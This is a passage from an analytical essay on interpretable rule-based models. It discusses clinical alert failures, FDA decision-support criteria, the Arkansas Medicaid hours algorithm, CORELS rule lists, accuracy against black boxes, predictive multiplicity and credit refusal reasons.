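There are reasons to doubt it. Suppose seven rules apply to a patient, k of them mention a certain factor, and the rules are otherwise alike. Under the formulas printed in the paper, the factor's relevance falls as k × log(7/k) rises.

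| Rules that mention the factor | k × log(7/k) | Rank for relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 0 | 1st |
| 1 of 7 | 1.95 | 2nd |
| 4 of 7 | 2.24 | 3rd |

A factor that appears in all seven rules ranks first, as the researchers intended. But a factor that appears in only one rule ranks above a factor that appears in four, contrary to their intent.

The score also doesn't show whether a factor raises or lowers the predicted risk. Body mass index scored as the most relevant factor in the whole model, and Umbrico and colleagues count this as agreement with clinical knowledge, since a high index is a known risk. But a model that had learned the relation backwards could give body mass index the same score. People could see an error like the asthma rule in the raw rules, but not in the displays they preferred.

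A study of whether experts find errors would have to plant some. Researchers could mix known mistakes into a set of sound rules, ask clinicians to flag the bad ones, and report

detection rate = planted errors flagged ÷ all planted errors

and

false-alarm rate = sound rules flagged ÷ all sound rules.

Suppose a panel reviews 300 rules, 10 of them wrong, and flags 9 of the wrong ones along with 29 of the others. Its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 10%, yet about three-quarters of the rules it flags are fine. The planted errors should include plausible ones, like the rule about heart failure, and the sound rules should include some surprising ones. Neither the MYCIN evaluation nor the lymphedema study measured anything like this.

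### Independent review in American device law

United States law relies on clinicians to check software in a more direct way. Since 2016, some software that advises health professionals has fallen outside the legal definition of a medical device, and so outside the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of devices. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and isn't binding. It sets out four criteria from the statute, all of which the software must meet:

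1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or offers recommendations.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The fourth criterion doesn't require an inspectable model, although it sounds like a legal preference for one. According to a March presentation by FDA staff, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the agency recommends that developers state the software's purpose and inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm and on what data, and show relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. This applies however complex the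 software is and whether or not it is proprietary, so a secret neural network with good labeling could apparently meet the criterion.

Such a label might have helped with the pneumonia model. A doctor who read that all the training data came from hospital patients would have had reason to be wary of using the model to send people home. But she would have learned that asthma lowered the predicted risk only if the software also showed how each fact affected the prediction.

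Readable rules don't guarantee an exemption either. The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, because people tend to rely too much on a machine's suggestions (automation bias) and have less chance to consider other information when they are short of time. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble can therefore pass the fourth criterion, but fails if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

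One of the FDA's examples is a program that, much as MYCIN did, recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Under the FDA's reading, software that gives a single recommendation fails the third criterion, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A modern MYCIN might therefore escape regulation for a routine infection. It probably wouldn't for acute meningitis, even if it explained its reasoning well, because the decision is so urgent.

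The criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible, but clinicians might not actually do the review. Faruq and Deoras's list of recommendations doesn't include testing whether professionals notice bad advice. The agency warns developers against information overload, which seems wise given how poorly laypeople did with a pricing formula on the screen.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when clinicians saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. It fell by 9.1 points when the biased predictions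 came with an explanation, an overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

These consultations were invented, so no patient was at risk, and the explanations were post-hoc images instead of rules. Defenders of readable rules can fairly argue that "aged 80 or over, so predict pneumonia" is far easier to reject than a coloured patch on an X-ray, though the clinician would still have to stop and read it.

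## Whether rules can be changed safely

After a reviewer finds a bad rule, someone has to change it without breaking anything else. With a neural network, this usually means retraining the model and testing all of it again. For some models with printed rules, it takes little more than editing the rule's text.

### Editing a score and editing a list

Point scores are the easiest to edit. If a developer changes the points for one fact, the total moves by the same amount for everyone with that fact and nobody else, so outcomes can change only for people near the threshold. In the sleep apnoea screen, for example, patients with a total above 1 go for a test. Suppose a clinic cuts the points for high blood pressure from 4 to 3. Only patients with high blood pressure and a total of exactly 2 lose their positive screen. They are women aged 60 or over with a body mass index below 30, and women under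 60 with an index of 40 or more. The clinic might not have expected the edit to change results only for women, but anyone can work this out in a few minutes.

Removing a rule from a list can be just as simple. All three rules in the recidivism list predict an arrest, so striking one out can only turn some predictions of "arrest" into "no arrest". Lists with mixed outcomes are harder. Here is an invented one for patients with pneumonia:

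1. If the patient's blood oxygen is low, admit.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is under 50, send home.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has heart failure, admit.
4. Otherwise, keep overnight for observation.

The hospital runs short of overnight beds, so a manager adds a rule that sends patients home if they have no fever, and puts it in second place. With made-up numbers for 1,000 patients, the result is:

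| Rule | Outcome | Patients before the edit | Patients after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | Admit | 150 | 150 |
| No fever (new) | Send home | – | 250 |
| Under 50 | Send home | 350 | 260 |
| Heart failure | Admit | 100 | 60 |
| Everyone else | Keep overnight | 400 | 280 |

Of the 250 patients who meet the new rule, 90 are under 50 and would have gone home anyway. Another 120, the ones the manager had in mind, would have stayed overnight. The other 40 have heart failure, and the hospital used to admit them. The heart-failure rule has not changed, but the new rule comes before it and sends these patients home. If the manager had put the new rule just above the last line, it would have changed the outcome only for the 120.

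The edit also makes the hospital's old evidence about the heart-failure rule unreliable, because that evidence came from patients with and without a fever, and now every patient who reaches the rule has one. Deleting a rule may not have the intended effect either. If a list contained the rule that asthma lowers risk, deleting it wouldn't ensure that patients with asthma were admitted, because each of them would move to the next rule that applied. In a rule set, a new rule may overlap with an old one and leave the outcome to a tie-breaker.

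### Reasons missing from the rules

Anyone changing a rule also needs to know what it is for. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes his attempt to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The rules left out the experts' strategy and most of their reasons, so this was less straightforward than he had expected.

One rule barred prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under 8. It didn't give the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when the infection might kill the child, but someone who edits the rule without knowing the reason can't tell whether an exception would be sensible or reckless.

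Some conditions in MYCIN's rules served to avoid unnecessary questions rather than to describe medical findings. A rule linking alcoholism to two kinds of bacteria applied only to patients over 17, on the assumption that children aren't alcoholics and the program didn't need to ask about them. Someone revising the rule could easily mistake 17 for an age at which the disease changes. The order of the conditions also mattered, because it affected which questions the program asked first. Swapping two conditions joined by "and" could therefore change a consultation, even though it makes no difference in logic.

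Other rules depended on what the rest of the system had failed to conclude. MYCIN tried one of them after all the ordinary rules about whether an organism needed oxygen, and applied it only if it still had no conclusion. If a doctor added an ordinary rule that reached even a tentative conclusion on that question, the existing rule would stop applying, and she could not tell this from the text of either rule.

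Clancey later reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, and it took many hours with the original rule-writers to work out what their rules were for. He wanted future rule-writers to record their reasons and the purpose of each condition, though he admitted that this would burden them. MYCIN had also performed well without such records. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) argued more modestly that recorded reasons don't prove a rule is correct, but help people understand why someone wrote it and improve it later.

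With enough rules, upkeep becomes a permanent job. XCON, a program that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure customers' computers, had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that it had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a language designed to make maintenance easier. Some of this work would have been needed even without readable rules, because DEC kept changing the products that the program had to configure.

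### Hospital alerts that stopped working

Hospitals run hundreds of much simpler rules, which warn doctors about a drug or remind them to order a test. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an investigation of four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two of which had gone unnoticed for more than a year.

One involved amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. If a patient had taken it for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year, the system issued an alert suggesting one. In November 2009 the drug's internal code in the record system changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients got the new code, which the rule didn't include, but they wouldn't have triggered an alert in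 their first year anyway. The error therefore had no visible effect for the first year. After that the number of alerts fell slowly, as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

In February 2013 the alert failed to appear for several test patients while one of the researchers was demonstrating the system to colleagues. Staff fixed the alert the next day. By then the system had produced 23,519 of these alerts, 9,774 fewer than the 33,293 predicted by the researchers' model of normal traffic. Probably far fewer than 9,774 patients missed a reminder, because one patient can set off the same alert several times.

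The team then plotted the daily count for each of the hospital's 201 active alerts and looked for anything odd. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead, which Massachusetts law requires, had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Someone had added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status to the rule without specifying either. The software treated an unfinished condition as false, so no child could meet the rule's conditions. Wright and colleagues suspect that an employee had meant to edit a different rule. The alert was broken for 850 days, and they estimate that it failed to appear about 177,000 times.

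The other two failures produced too many alerts instead of too few, and users complained almost immediately. In one, programmers had tidied up some code without meaning to change what it did, and the system began recommending mammograms for a two-month-old boy. Doctors are much more likely to notice a reminder like that than a missing one.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the executives responsible for hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 (93%) had seen at least one such malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Eighteen had seen failures caused by changes to codes or data fields. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only nine from routine testing of the running system. None was totally confident of catching every failure before it reached users. The survey went to a professional mailing list, and people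 who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to answer, so the true rate is probably not 93%. But a follow-up study, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018), found similar patterns across organisations and record systems.

### The rule as written and the rule as coded

A doctor who read the thyroid rule in English would have found nothing wrong with it. The written rule named amiodarone, but the code referred to drug number 40, which meant amiodarone for years and then stopped meaning it. Experts usually validate the written rule, so they can miss errors like this in the coded rule that is applied to patients.

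The same gap appeared in Arkansas. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers to help disabled and elderly people at home there, and nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the state began setting the hours in January 2016 with Resource Utilization Groups, a method that sorts people into groups by applying fixed rules to the answers from an assessment. The department says the federal government approved the programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool.

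Many people lost hours. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for the recipients, puts the share at about half in KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*. State officials replied that a substantial percentage had gained hours and that the new assessment was more objective than the nurses had been. Two people who lost hours sued in May 2016. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that one was Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and used the programme to pay his parents to look after him.

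The litigation exposed mistakes in the software. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a 2018 report in The Verge, describes two. The company that installed the system had used a version that didn't account for diabetes and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy mistake gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Someone who studied only the published method could not have discovered either mistake.

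Explicit rules did help here, because the software could be compared with a written method. A learned network might have given people with cerebral palsy too few hours without departing from any specification. But lawyers made the comparison only two years after the cuts began, and they needed the power to demand documents and question witnesses to do it. In May 2018, as the Associated Press (2018) reported, a state judge barred the department from using the formula because it hadn't given the public adequate notice, a ruling that would have applied even if the software had contained no mistakes.

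### Tests, solvers and records

Software engineers use regression tests to check that a change hasn't broken a working program. After every change, they rerun a full set of cases with known correct answers. Wright and colleagues recommend doing the same for hospital rules, including rules the change wasn't meant to affect, and having someone other than the person who made the change do the testing. One test case with a two-year-old patient would have exposed the broken lead alert.

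Regression tests could have missed the amiodarone failure. If the stored test patients had been on the drug since before the change, their records would still have contained code 40, and the alert would have kept passing its test. Only a newly entered patient would have revealed the problem. The change also happened outside the rules, so a hospital that ran its tests only after editing a rule would have had no reason to run them. Regression tests also preserve whatever answers people once thought correct, including any mistaken ones.

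A solver like the one that checked the reasons for CalFresh decisions doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right examples. In a rule list with conditions p₁, p₂ and so on, rule k can decide a case only if some possible person x satisfies

pₖ(x) and not p₁(x) and … and not pₖ₋₁(x).

If no such person exists, the rule is dead. A solver that knew how the hospital's software treated unfinished conditions could have flagged the lead rule this way. It can also look for everyone whose outcome an edit changes, meaning every x for which

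old(x) ≠ new(x).

For the pneumonia list, one of the answers would be "aged 50 or over, heart failure, normal oxygen, no fever: from admit to send home". A doctor would see the danger in that line much sooner than in the edited rules. But a solver can't identify code 40 as obsolete unless someone supplies that information, and it can't determine which of two contradictory rules is right.

Records of past versions should at least show who changed what. At Brigham and Women's, employees were supposed to log every edit by hand, but the log had no entry for any change to the lead rule after 2006. Few people knew that there was also an automatic log, and a software fault had made it unreliable. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to see earlier versions of the rule. Even a complete log wouldn't have included the reason someone added a question about smoking to a rule for toddlers.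 Clancey wanted people to write down such reasons.

Naming an owner for each rule makes somebody responsible for knowing such things. Wright and colleagues found that users often knew about malfunctions while the developers and the people in charge of patient safety mostly did not, so having one obvious person to tell would probably have shortened some of the failures. It would have done little about the amiodarone failure, because nobody told the people who maintained the rule that the code had changed. Counting the alerts each day and investigating sudden changes was simpler than any of these remedies, but it detected three of the four failures.

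### When laypeople or a language model edit the rules

Most of these accidents happened to professionals who weren't trying to change how the rules made decisions. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people do try. They recruited 43 people through a university mailing list and showed them small decision trees that predicted income, house prices or heart disease. One group could only read the tree, another could rewrite it by hand, and a third could rewrite it with an AI that suggested improvements.

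Everyone also received a guideline, a short tree that stood in for the background knowledge a professional might bring. The researchers had derived the guideline from one part of the data and trained the AI on another. They then measured the final models' accuracy on both parts.

| Group | Accuracy on data like the AI's training data | Accuracy on data like the guideline's |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% |
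| Edited by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edited with AI suggestions | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Editing by hand lowered performance by 19 percentage points on the original data. It seems to have raised performance by about 22 points on the guideline's data, although the overall difference between the groups on that measure wasn't statistically significant. Reading the tree therefore isn't enough to tell whether the edits improved the model, because that depends on the data it will be used on. A doctor who rewrites a national model to fit her own patients may be right to do so, but another hospital should test her version before adopting it.

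People who edited the rules also understood their models better. On heart disease, those who edited by hand correctly anticipated 89% of the AI's predictions before looking at its rules, compared with 61% for people who had only read them. The comparison favours the editors, because they were predicting the behaviour of rules they had written themselves. In an earlier session with 14 students, most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. One said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic.

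The group with AI help took less than half as long and accepted about 90% of the suggested edits. One participant didn't insist on her own structure because she thought the AI's would be better. Many of the suggestions may have been good, but an acceptance rate that high gives little assurance that people were checking them.

In the system built by Xu and colleagues, a language model does all the drafting and revising. It works from a statistical summary of the patient data, plus medical background and suggested thresholds that also come from a language model. The software uses a ranked list of performance criteria to choose which version to return. If the hospital later starts recording a new measurement or drops an old one, the model revises the existing program instead of starting again. This kind of upkeep exhausted people at DEC, so automating it could be an advantage.

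It also means the rules can change a great deal between the first draft and the last. Suppose the first draft has a sensitivity of 0.95, so it flags 95% of the patients who will die, but a specificity of 0.15, so it clears only 15% of those who will survive. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 will die, it flags 95 of those who will die and 765 of the 900 who will survive. To be useful, later versions have to reverse hundreds of those decisions. A doctor who approved the first draft would have approved a program that treats most patients differently from the one the hospital ends up running.

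The final version has passed a test on data, but the rule that asthma lowers risk would pass one too. A language model supplied the medical background, so that isn't an independent check either. Somebody who knows the field still has to review the final program and every later revision. Because the system keeps its valid versions, a reviewer could read only the lines that had changed since her last approval. In the pneumonia list, the change would have been one harmless-looking line about fever, so she would also need to see which patients it sent home.

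## Whether readable models give up accuracy

Rudin says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data are carefully prepared tables of meaningful facts. Many people assume instead that a readable model must predict less accurately, so that a hospital or court insisting on readable rules would have to accept extra mistakes. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, but she doesn't claim that a simple model always does as well. She allows that some high-stakes problem might need a black box, though by 2019 she hadn't come across one.

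Rudin also argues that tests on a fixed dataset understate the value of being able to read a model, because they don't measure the gains from correcting the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Reading the results exposed mistakes in the records and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

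### Predicting arrests in Florida

The best-known comparison uses the records from Broward County. Angelino and colleagues divided 6,907 people into ten groups, learned a rule list from nine of them, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each group. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and they counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of arrest. On average, the rule lists predicted correctly for 66.5% of people and COMPAS for 66.0%, a difference far smaller than the variation between groups.

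*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that a linear formula using only two facts, age and number of past convictions, was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137. In the same study, 400 laypeople online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

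The results are stronger evidence that COMPAS predicts poorly than that short lists predict well. About 46% of the people in the records were arrested again, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 54% of the time. The lists improve on that by about 12 percentage points and still misclassify a third of people.

COMPAS is also a poor test of whether complexity helps, because experts designed it by hand and its secret formula seems to be fairly simple. The rule lists also had the advantage of learning from Broward County's own records. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, learned from the same records and did no better than the lists, which is better evidence for Rudin's claim. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review of recidivism models, found that logistic regression and random forests performed similarly.

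One reason for the tie may be that the Florida records contain little besides age, sex and criminal history. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with laypeople and got nearly the same result, then tried other data. In one dataset, they added ten facts about such things as employment and drug use. The half of the group that their logistic regression ranked as riskiest included 80% of the people who later returned to prison. For laypeople given the same facts, the figure was 58%, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Logistic regression ranked people better with the extra facts, so a list restricted to two or three facts would probably have been less accurate.

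### How software finds the best rule list

Short lists do well partly because of how CORELS searches for them. Older programs add one condition at a time and never reconsider the early choices, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS looks for the whole list with the lowest total of error plus λ for each rule. It can't try every list, because the Florida records supplied about 122 candidate conditions, enough for roughly 25 billion lists of exactly five rules. Instead it uses a method called branch and bound:

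1. Keep a record of the best complete list so far and its total.
2. Take a partial list and count the mistakes that its rules already make.
3. Calculate a lower bound, which is those mistakes as a share of all cases, plus λ times the number of rules.
4. If the bound is no lower than the best total so far, discard the partial list and every longer list that begins with it.
5. Otherwise, add each possible next rule and repeat.

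Discarding the longer lists is safe because each added rule increases the penalty and can't correct earlier mistakes, since the first rule that applies to a case decides it.

Suppose there are 1,000 past cases, the penalty per rule (λ) is 0.01, and the best list so far has three rules and makes 330 mistakes. Its error rate plus penalty is 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. A partial list of two rules has already made 345 mistakes, so any list that begins with those rules must total at least 0.345 + 0.02 = 0.365. CORELS can therefore discard the partial list, along with nearly 1.7 million five-rule lists that begin the same way.

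Other bounds save more work. If ten people have identical recorded facts and four of them were arrested again, any model will be wrong about at least four of the ten. With this bound, CORELS took about a minute on the Florida data. It found the best list in roughly the first second and spent the rest proving that no other list was better. Without the bound, it ran out of memory after more than two hours.

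The proof covers only the training records and lists made from the candidate conditions, each of which combined at most two facts. But it is useful when a black box is more accurate, because the developers then know that a better search wouldn't have found a list of this kind that matched it.

### Loans, and a measurable gap

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build and explain a black box that predicted loan defaults. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered a readable additive model and won a prize. She reports that readable models and black boxes performed equally well on FICO's data.

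Readable models have compared less favorably on later loan data. Researchers usually report AUC for such comparisons, because the share of correct predictions is not very informative when the outcome is rare. In one of the datasets that Lin and colleagues used, only 11% of people were arrested for a violent crime. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same as predicting that nobody would be arrested. AUC, which was also used in the pneumonia comparison, measures how well a model ranks people by risk. For loans, it is the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random repayer, with ties counted as half.

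Suppose two borrowers default, with predicted risks of 60% and 30%, and three repay, with predicted risks of 50%, 20% and 10%. The model gives the defaulter the higher risk in five of the six pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, all but the 30% and 50% pair, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order counts, halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged.

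*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network had 0.792. Out of 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the network would correctly rank about 58 more than the regression, which could be worth a good deal of money to a lender.

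The network also produced a larger approval gap for a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group than logistic regression did. Alcarva measured this with the disparate-impact ratio, which is the group's approval rate divided by everyone else's. It was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the network, although neither model used the sensitive facts directly. After standard corrections, one model had a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765, better than the uncorrected logistic regression on both measures. A lender could correct the logistic regression too, so the comparison doesn't show that only one type of model can be fair.

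The gap in accuracy is real, but logistic regression was the only readable model in the comparison. Like a point score, it misses the effect of a combination of facts unless someone has entered that combination as a separate item. A rule model or an additive model with curves might have narrowed the gap.

Which model performs best can also depend on the measure. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) tested several models on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset about borrowers. A small decision tree had an AUC of 0.766, well below the 0.839 of XGBoost, which adds together many trees. But the tree's predicted probabilities were closer to the actual default rates, and it scored slightly higher on net benefit, which weighs correct warnings against false alarms. A new point score performed about as well as logistic regression while using far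 fewer terms.

### Networks trained on many tables

Since Rudin's paper, tabular foundation models have raised the accuracy that readable models must match. These neural networks are trained in advance on many tables. Given a new table, they use the rows with known outcomes to predict the others, without further training. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that its model beats carefully tuned tree programs such as XGBoost. *TabTune* (2025) reports that tabular foundation models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than these programs.

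The lead doesn't hold on every dataset. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on a diabetes dataset (0.842 to 0.828) but lower on the intensive-care databases MIMIC (0.792 to 0.819) and eICU (0.759 to 0.792). *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that an earlier version, TabPFN v2, performed poorly when the available columns changed.

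Few studies compare these networks directly with readable models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, using health survey data from 442,067 Americans. The models were given 37 facts about each person and had to identify who had ever had a heart attack.

| Model | Kind | AUC |
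|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Readable | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Readable | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | Black box | 0.8430 |
| TabICL | Tabular foundation model | 0.8440 |

The explainable boosting machine, the kind of model Caruana and colleagues used to draw risk curves for pneumonia, scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

The choice of facts mattered much more than the choice of model. Earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.89 on this survey. Bin Tareaf and colleagues got the same result when they included two more facts, a chest scan and an earlier diagnosis of heart disease. Both can be consequences of a heart attack, so they are little use for screening people who haven't been diagnosed. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. A doctor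 could have spotted the problem by reading the list of survey questions, whichever model was used.

This is strong evidence that a readable model can match the best black boxes, but the readable models here have 37 facts, and nobody would work through one in their head. Very short models have a weaker record. *TT-Sparse* (2026) tested rule-learning programs on 28 datasets and found that optimal decision trees often had the simplest rules but frequently predicted less well. The paper's own, more complicated rules predicted nearly as well as a strong neural network on several datasets, including the COMPAS records and two sets of credit data.

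A developer also can't tell in advance which readable model to use. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and features of the data such as its size didn't reliably indicate which would do best. A developer who finds an accuracy gap with one readable model, as with the southern European loans, therefore still knows little about how well the best readable model would do.

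### Images and free text

Rudin's claim doesn't cover short rules about raw images, where she says neural networks have a large advantage. A mole can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a rule about the brightness of one pixel would be useless. In the bird species test, the concept models that worked from photographs were right about twice as often as classifiers limited to the features a person had labelled.

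Rudin's alternative for images is a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of the training photographs. It might match a bird's head to one sparrow's head and its throat to another sparrow's throat, then add up the similarities to identify the species. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. A person can check the sum and look at the matching pictures, but the network still determines what counts as similar.

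Free text raises a related difficulty, because a person or program must first work out whether a doctor's note mentions, say, chest pain. This step may need a language model. A short rule model might then do well, but only if the first step is accurate.

### Many models that are nearly as good

Accurate readable models may be common because data often allow many different models to perform almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts. For a family of models H, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within ε of the best:

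{h in H : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε}.

R is the share of past cases a model gets wrong, and h₀ is the model with the lowest R. If h₀ is wrong 33% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set includes every model that is wrong at most 34% of the time.

Rudin argues that when the set of nearly optimal models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This is a theory, and a large set could in principle contain only complicated models, but the theory fits the evidence fairly well. Rearrest is hard to predict from the available facts, so we should expect many models to be about equally accurate, and they are. Sets of readable models can also be large. For one standard dataset about incomes, *Falling Trees* (2026) reports an average of 794 nearly optimal rule lists.

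Having so many similarly accurate models also makes it harder to justify any one list to the person it is used to judge. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun propose two measures of the problem. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one of these models. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the best model were swapped for one of the others.

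Here is an invented example with 1,000 defendants in four groups, where a model must make the same prediction for everyone in a group.

| Group | People | Arrested again | Best prediction | Extra mistakes if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 52 | Arrest | 4 |
| B | 100 | 51 | Arrest | 2 |
| C | 100 | 49 | No arrest | 2 |
| Everyone else | 700 | 140 | No arrest | 420 |

The best model makes 48 + 49 + 49 + 140 = 286 mistakes. If ε is half a percentage point, a model in the set can make up to five more. A model can reverse the prediction for any one of A, B and C and stay in the set, so all 300 of these people could have received the opposite answer, and ambiguity is 30%. One model can reverse both B and C, which adds four mistakes, but reversing A as well would bring the increase to eight in total, so discrepancy is 20%.

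Marx and colleagues calculated both measures for linear formulas on 5,380 of the Florida records. The best formula was wrong for 32.7% of people. Among formulas with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, one disagreed with the best formula for 17% of people, and 44% of people would have received a different prediction from at least one. On a separate set of records about violent crime, the share who would have received a different prediction from at least one such formula was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people.

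Retraining a model a few times can miss most of this. When the researchers fitted 1,100 versions of logistic regression with different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10% instead of 44%. Better prediction would leave less room for conflict, because two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. Discrepancy can therefore be at most 2R(h₀) + ε, which is about 66% for a model as inaccurate as the Florida one and 11% for a model with a 5% error rate.

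Rule lists for the Florida data disagree in the same way about people like Marcus, who is 22 and has two prior offences. Angelino and colleagues print other optimal lists besides the one in the opening section. CORELS found these lists when the researchers changed the training records, the penalty or the facts available. All of them are about as accurate as COMPAS.

| Rule list | Age at which Marcus's prediction becomes "no arrest" |
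|---|---|
| Typical list in seven of the ten test runs | 23 |
| The list in the opening section | 24 |
| List using only age and prior offences | 25 |
| Typical list in the other three runs | 26 |

Black boxes have this problem too, and it is harder to see when nobody can read the alternatives. Rudin regards the variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, but they may still have many to choose from. Marx and colleagues tried to break the tie by picking the formula with the most equal accuracy across racial groups, but 102 formulas remained within a percentage point of the best on that measure as well.

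Reporting probabilities would help in the invented example, since a judge who saw "51%" for group B and "49%" for group C would know not to treat them very differently. But it isn't a complete solution. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that models that agree on every yes-or-no answer can still give the same person quite different risks. Marx and colleagues recommend that developers report conflicting predictions as routinely as they report error. An organisation could then give people with conflicting predictions the benefit of the doubt, let those affected help choose the model, or decide not to use one.

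Giving Marcus the benefit of the doubt at 24 would mean predicting "no arrest". A court that preferred the list with the cutoff at 26 would have to explain why releasing someone who is arrested again is worse than detaining someone who wouldn't have been arrested again, because it couldn't defend its choice on accuracy.

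## Credit: whether applicants can use a published score

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Citing the lender's internal policy or the applicant's failure to reach the required score doesn't count as giving a reason.

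### Choosing the reasons for a refusal

The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender pick out the scorecard items on which an applicant did worst by finding where her score falls furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants. It also accepts other methods that give similar results.

The two comparisons can disagree. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 70:

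| Item | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 28 | 38 |
| Card balances | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Total | 45 | 73 | 77 |

She is furthest behind applicants who barely passed on time at her address, by 15 points, and furthest behind the average for all applicants on missed payments, by 18. A lender could lawfully list either reason first. The notice would probably mention both, since the commentary sets no fixed number of reasons and only warns that more than four are unlikely to help.

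Even a complete list wouldn't tell her how to get the loan. She is 25 points short, and if she had lived at her address as long as the people who barely passed, she would gain only 15. She can't work this out herself, because the lender has to give her reasons but doesn't have to give her the points. But under another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, she can get a free copy of the credit report the lender used and dispute any mistakes in it.

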